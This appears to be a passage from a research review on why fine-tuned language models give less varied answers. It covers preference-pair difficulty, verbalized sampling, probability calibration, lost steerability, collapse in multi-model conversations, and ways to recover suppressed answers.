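Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two datasets, training on only the easier 50–60% of preference pairs worked better than training on all of them. It raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9–16% over ordinary DPO. Presenting the pairs in order of difficulty added little, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the difficult ones. The best share of pairs to train on rose with model size, from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion.

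Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the most difficult 40% of pairs did not help, which is evidence against wrong labels as the explanation. Changing the learning rate didn't help either. Gao and colleagues conclude that these pairs exceed the model's capacity. Displacement could also contribute, though the study did not test it. When the model represents two responses similarly, training it to favor either one over the other can shift probability to something else.

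These results measure win rates, so they don't show whether difficult pairs narrow a model's answers. A loss above log 2 means that a model trained on other pairs ranks the rejected answer above the preferred one. Some of these pairs may record an unusual but reasonable preference, such as a taste for unrhymed verse in a dataset where most raters like rhyme, so removing them could itself reduce variety.

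### When the fixed data lacks better answers

A defender of the exploration hypothesis can reply that the failure to explore may have happened earlier, when the fixed data was produced. If the people or models that wrote the responses seldom produced good unusual answers, the dataset will contain few of them, and SFT will teach the model to leave them out. All of the Think line's SFT examples came from two models, and at least one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had been trained with reinforcement learning. SFT could then pass a teacher's exploration failure on to its student. Preference data can have the same gap. Zhang, Milli and colleagues, for example, found that their candidate responses seldom expressed traditional values.

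The reply is plausible for SFT, but it turns the hypothesis into a claim about how developers collect data, rather than about a loop in which the model reinforces its own samples. The experiments with restricted story topics also show that a narrow dataset narrows a model in the same way whatever made the dataset narrow. The dataset has the same gap whether a teacher never sampled a topic or a developer deleted it. Exploration in the student's later training could help fill that gap, but so could better examples, as the survey experiments suggest.

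Missing data can't explain squeezing. In the three-answer example, the model already gave the second answer 9% of the time, and lost it because of an update against a different answer.

Even when a dataset contains a good rare answer, DPO may not teach the model to produce it, because the loss measures progress relative to the reference model. Suppose the preferred answer starts at a probability of one in a trillion and β is 0.1. By the time the push toward it has shrunk to a fifth of its initial strength, the ratio of its probability to the rejected answer's has grown about 3.5 billion times. Even if all of that growth came from the preferred answer, the model would produce it only 0.35% of the time. SFT on the same answer would keep pushing strongly, because its loss stays high until the answer is common. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025), which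 concerns models that describe images, argues that DPO can never teach a preferred response whose probability under the reference model is near zero, but "never" is too strong unless that probability is exactly zero.

*Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025), also about image-describing models, finds that a model's dominant errors remain dominant after DPO on other models' responses. The rejected responses contain those other models' mistakes, so training never directly discourages the errors that the model itself makes most often. Developers have to sample from the model they are training to find those errors. This supports a limited part of the exploration account, in which on-policy samples help because they reveal what the model does too often, even if they contain nothing new.

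## Whether the missing answers can still be drawn out

A fine-tuned model may still be able to produce an answer it has stopped giving. If a different prompt brings the answer out, fine-tuning suppressed it without erasing it. If no prompt does, either fine-tuning erased the answer or the model never learned it. Testing the base model can help separate those two cases, because fine-tuning can only erase an answer the base model had already learned.

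Recovering a missing answer shows that the model learned it, but not why it became rare. The sampling loop, a weak KL penalty and raters who like familiar text could each make an answer rare while leaving it recoverable. A failed recovery is weaker evidence, because a better prompt might still work.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed a prompting method called verbalized sampling alongside their work on typicality bias. They prompt the model for five responses, each with a numeric probability, and tell it to sample at random from the full distribution. In another version, they request only responses with a probability below a set threshold, such as 0.10. Lowering the threshold made the responses more varied.

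The method relies on each kind of prompt having its own most likely reply. The most likely reply to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is the most typical joke, but the most likely reply to a request for five jokes is a list, and few lists in the training text repeat one joke five times. So even a model that always gives its most likely reply will produce several different jokes. Asking for probabilities should also bring the list closer to what the model learned in pretraining. Direct prompts for the name of a US state kept returning a few states, such as California and Texas. But the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet wrote down, averaged over ten trials, were close to the frequencies of state names in a large pretraining corpus (a KL divergence of 0.12).

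On poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting for the same total number of responses. Human ratings rose by 25.7%, and the method recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. These results are good evidence that much of the variety in creative writing survives fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence for typicality bias, because asking for a list should help whenever one reply has become too likely, whatever the reason.

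In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the probabilities matter or whether asking for a list is enough. They scored each set of answers by diversity coverage, the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the highest total possible for a set of that size. They used 23 questions with a fixed list of correct answers, such as the countries of North America, and 92 open-ended ones. The table shows coverage after 50 answers to the fixed-list questions and 200 to the open-ended ones.

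| Prompt | Llama 8B, fixed | GPT-4o, fixed | Llama 8B, open-ended | GPT-4o, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User prompt: list all answers | 88.6% | 89.8% | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| The same, with probabilities | 89.8% | 84.3% | 23.8% | 19.6% |
| System prompt: list all answers | 72.0% | 68.1% | 24.6% | 16.9% |
| The same, with probabilities | 79.2% | 68.6% | 25.5% | 17.5% |

Asking for probabilities helped a little in the system prompt but mostly hurt in the user prompt. Liu and colleagues conclude that verbalized sampling does about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. Their prompts asked for every possible answer instead of five, so the comparison tested the value of the probabilities more than the original method as a whole.

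Asking a model for a list draws out more distinct answers but lowers their average quality. On a set of real user queries, with a model picked at random for each one, 50 answers requested one at a time contained 13.7 distinct answers on average. When the prompt asked for all possible answers, 50 answers contained 27.8 distinct ones, but average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 on a ten-point scale. Answers later in a list tended to be worse. Coverage still rose from 9.9% to 18.1%, which means that much of the added variety was useful.

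Rewording a prompt without asking for a list seems to do less. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor. One cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to work out what most language models would write and then write something else. With these two, the most common idea's share of the responses that could be classified fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that was not statistically significant, and the share of responses that fitted no clear idea roughly doubled. The rewordings made the most common idea less dominant, but there is little evidence that they brought out new ones.

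### Why extra samples add little

Drawing more samples works poorly as a way to find the missing answers, even though it should eventually find any that are still in the model. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines 14 models to explain why. GPT-5.5, for example, kept answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

They blame poor calibration. Here, calibration refers to how the model divides probability among valid and invalid next tokens, rather than the usual meaning of how well its confidence matches how often it is right. A model has good order calibration if it ranks every valid token above every invalid one, and good shape calibration if it spreads its probability evenly over the valid tokens.

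To measure order calibration, the researchers tried different next tokens in a partly written response, from the most likely down to about the 80,000th. The model completed the text after each one, and a second model judged whether the result was valid. In a story-writing test with Qwen3.5-35B, valid tokens appeared far down the ranking, mixed in with invalid ones. Any method that keeps only the top-ranked tokens must therefore discard some valid tokens or keep some invalid ones. Larger models were only slightly better.

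Poor shape calibration reduces variety even when the order is perfect. Suppose every step of a response offers two valid tokens, ranked first and second, and each token is a tenth as likely as the one above it. The first token then gets 90% of the probability, the second 9%, and all the invalid tokens together 1%. After ten steps, about 90% of responses are valid, but the valid ones are only as varied as 21 equally likely responses, although 1,024 are possible. A higher temperature would even out the two valid tokens, but it would also give more probability to the invalid ones, as it did with text-davinci-002. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove more generally that if probabilities fall geometrically down the ranking and nearly all output must be valid, diversity shrinks exponentially with the number of steps that offer a choice.

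Two tests suggest that valid alternatives are present but hard to reach. The first asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random US state. A filter that was given the number of valid next tokens at each step, but not which ones they were, achieved full variety without any invalid answers. The model had therefore ranked the valid tokens first, and the only problem was how it distributed probability among them. The second test used open-ended prompts and restricted the first two steps to tokens already judged valid. Average embedding diversity was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff and 0.25 without a filter, though the results varied widely.

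This helps explain why 512 samples included so few of the known solutions on ModeBench, and why asking for a list works better than repeated sampling. Suppose a model gives one answer 99% of the time, a second 0.9% of the time and a third 0.1% of the time. Repeated sampling takes about 1,000 attempts on average to produce the third answer, while a list without repeats includes it by the third item.

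The study does not establish which training stage causes the poor calibration. Its measure of diversity also treats all valid responses as equally desirable, which suits requests for a random state better than requests for a story.

### "Can't" and "won't"

Asking a model for one particular alternative is a stricter test than asking for several answers, because the model can't choose which alternative to give. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of a value question, then checked whether they could still take the other side on request.

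Each question described an everyday decision with two reasonable actions, one for each end of a cultural value, such as individualism versus collectivism. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model towards each end of six values. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. They kept all questions about work and family out of training to see whether the effects would spread to new topics.

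At regular points during training, the researchers asked each test question in two ways. A neutral prompt measured the model's default. A steering prompt described one end of the value and told the model to answer accordingly. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instruction for both ends.

The models' default shifted before they lost the ability to take the other side. Under SFT, they chose the trained side on nearly all test questions early in the first pass through the data, but could still take the other side when told to. This ability declined with more training, and when steering failed, the models chose the trained side whatever the instruction. In RLHF and DPO, a weaker KL penalty made the decline worse.

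Both effects spread to the questions about work and family. They also spread to answers in the model's own words, although training had used only multiple-choice questions. These answers changed more slowly, and some model versions that no longer picked the other side's option could still argue for it.

Too little exploration can't explain this loss of steerability. SFT and DPO involve no sampling, and in the RLHF runs the researchers calculated the average reward over both options exactly instead of estimating it from rollouts. But they deliberately made the training signal one-sided, so the results show what strong one-sided training can do and don't measure how much steerability commercial models have lost.

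Dierking and colleagues then tested whether models that failed to give the other side's answer could still recognize it. They showed the model the same question and value description, but asked only which of the two actions expressed that value. If the model identified the right action for both ends but did not follow the steering prompt, they counted a "won't" failure. If it could do neither, they counted a "can't" failure. Most were "can't" failures, and recognition often declined at nearly the same rate as steerability.

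Models that can't give the missing answers may still have the knowledge. Random guessing would identify both ends correctly on about 25% of questions, but the final Llama-3.1 models scored near zero. They must have been choosing the same action whichever value the prompt described, which suggests a bias toward that action more than a lack of knowledge.

The researchers fine-tuned these final models only on recognition questions with correct answers, covering both ends of each value. After a few updates, recognition and steerability had both risen from near zero to over 90% on test questions, while the models largely kept their trained default. This quick recovery also suggests that much of the knowledge had survived. However, some of the improvement may be transfer between the two tasks, since the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording.

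The same paper proposes a way to prevent the default from collapsing. The developer specifies how often each view should appear, and training penalises departures from that target. In theory, this changes only how often each view appears, not how the model expresses it. For example, suppose ordinary RLHF would favour one view by 99 to 1, and the target is an even split. If the penalty and the original objective have equal weight, the result is about 10 to 1.

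In the practical version, a language model places each response on a scale between the two views, and the penalty applies to the average over many prompts. In two preliminary experiments, the penalty moved the mix of views on one value closer to its target while the reward pushed the model being trained towards one end of the scale for another value. But a model could meet such a target and still give collapsed answers to each prompt, by always taking one side on half of the prompts and the other side on the rest.

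### Models in long conversations

Some narrowing has persisted despite both prompting and training. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, had three copies of a model talk to one another for 200 to 1,000 rounds, with no topic or goal. The models kept using new words, but the content stayed close to where it had started. In 15 runs of 1,000 rounds, the average embedding distance between the first ten rounds and the last 500 was 0.19. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, moved further from their starting points.

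The researchers tried 13 kinds of intervention, including raising the temperature, explicitly telling the models to be diverse, removing their memory, mixing models from different developers, and interrupting the conversation with unrelated material. None reliably made the conversations range more widely. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 gave Phi-4 about 36 times as large a vocabulary, but its average distance from the starting point fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Reinforcement learning with a reward for diversity made separate conversations less alike, but only because each broke down into its own repetitive, often nonsensical text.

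Kong and colleagues suspect that generation itself is the cause. Each reply becomes part of the text that the model reads before writing the next one, so patterns that are already common become more likely. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attention heads that copy earlier sequences grew stronger as the conversation went on. The content also settled when a single model continued from its own output, so the effect doesn't require several models. Nam and colleagues similarly found that a model's earlier answers narrow its later ones.

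The evidence for this explanation is limited. Most conditions had only three runs per model, so the study could have missed modest improvements, and it tested only one or a few versions of each intervention. The researchers tested whether alignment was to blame by using two models that hobbyists had fine-tuned to refuse less. Those models were still fine-tuned, so the test can't separate the effects of generation from those of fine-tuning in general. The study also measures how far a conversation moves, whereas mode collapse concerns independent answers to one prompt, so its results don't contradict the gains from asking for a list.

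### Recovering answers to hard prompts

Different kinds of narrowing therefore call for different remedies. Asking for several answers often works for jokes, poems and short factual lists. After strong one-sided training made models ignore instructions, a little retraining restored their ability to follow them. Neither prompting nor training has reliably made long conversations between models more varied. Hard prompts could fall into any of these groups, and there is much less evidence about them.

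The most relevant test changes the model's weights instead of the prompt. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) restored a block of consecutive layers to their pretrained weights in three fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To choose the block, they asked for random digits and letters within a given range and picked the block that gave the most even spread while keeping at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's validity. The restored models' creative writing was 42.5% more varied on average, with a 2.1% drop in quality. Restoring the same number of layers at the start of the network changed little, and restoring the last layers could reduce accuracy.

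For each model, they then collected 100 school mathematics problems that the fine-tuned version got wrong when it always took the most likely token. With random sampling, the restored models had a higher pass@k than the fine-tuned ones at every k from 1 to 64. This suggests that fine-tuning had made some correct solutions less accessible. Part of the gain may come from using problems the fine-tuned model had failed, which gives any altered model an advantage. However, averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights across the whole network helped less, so this selection is unlikely to explain the full gain. The result doesn't show whether fine-tuning suppressed the answers or erased them, because the pretrained layers could bring back something that fine-tuning had removed.

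If a prompt can recover a correct answer, it can also supply successful rollouts for training, as in P2O. *PRISM* (2026) describes a related way to train a model to produce varied answers on demand. This training kept rollouts diverse during later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and avoided the collapse seen after standard SFT. But if no prompt brings out a correct answer, training needs outside information, as in POPE.

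Researchers could tell which case applies by giving the base model and the fine-tuned model the same hard problems, once with a plain prompt and once with a request for several different solutions. PCMD, ModeBench's measure of variety, would leave out the problems that a model nearly always fails. d'Aliberti and colleagues also define distinct@K, the expected number of different correct solutions in K samples, which includes these problems and counts a complete failure as zero.

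If the fine-tuned model produces fewer solutions than the base model when given the plain prompt, but as many when asked for several, fine-tuning has suppressed the missing solutions. If it produces fewer with both prompts, a short round of retraining like the recognition repair could test whether it still has the knowledge. If the base model produces no solutions with either prompt, even over many samples, fine-tuning probably had none to suppress.
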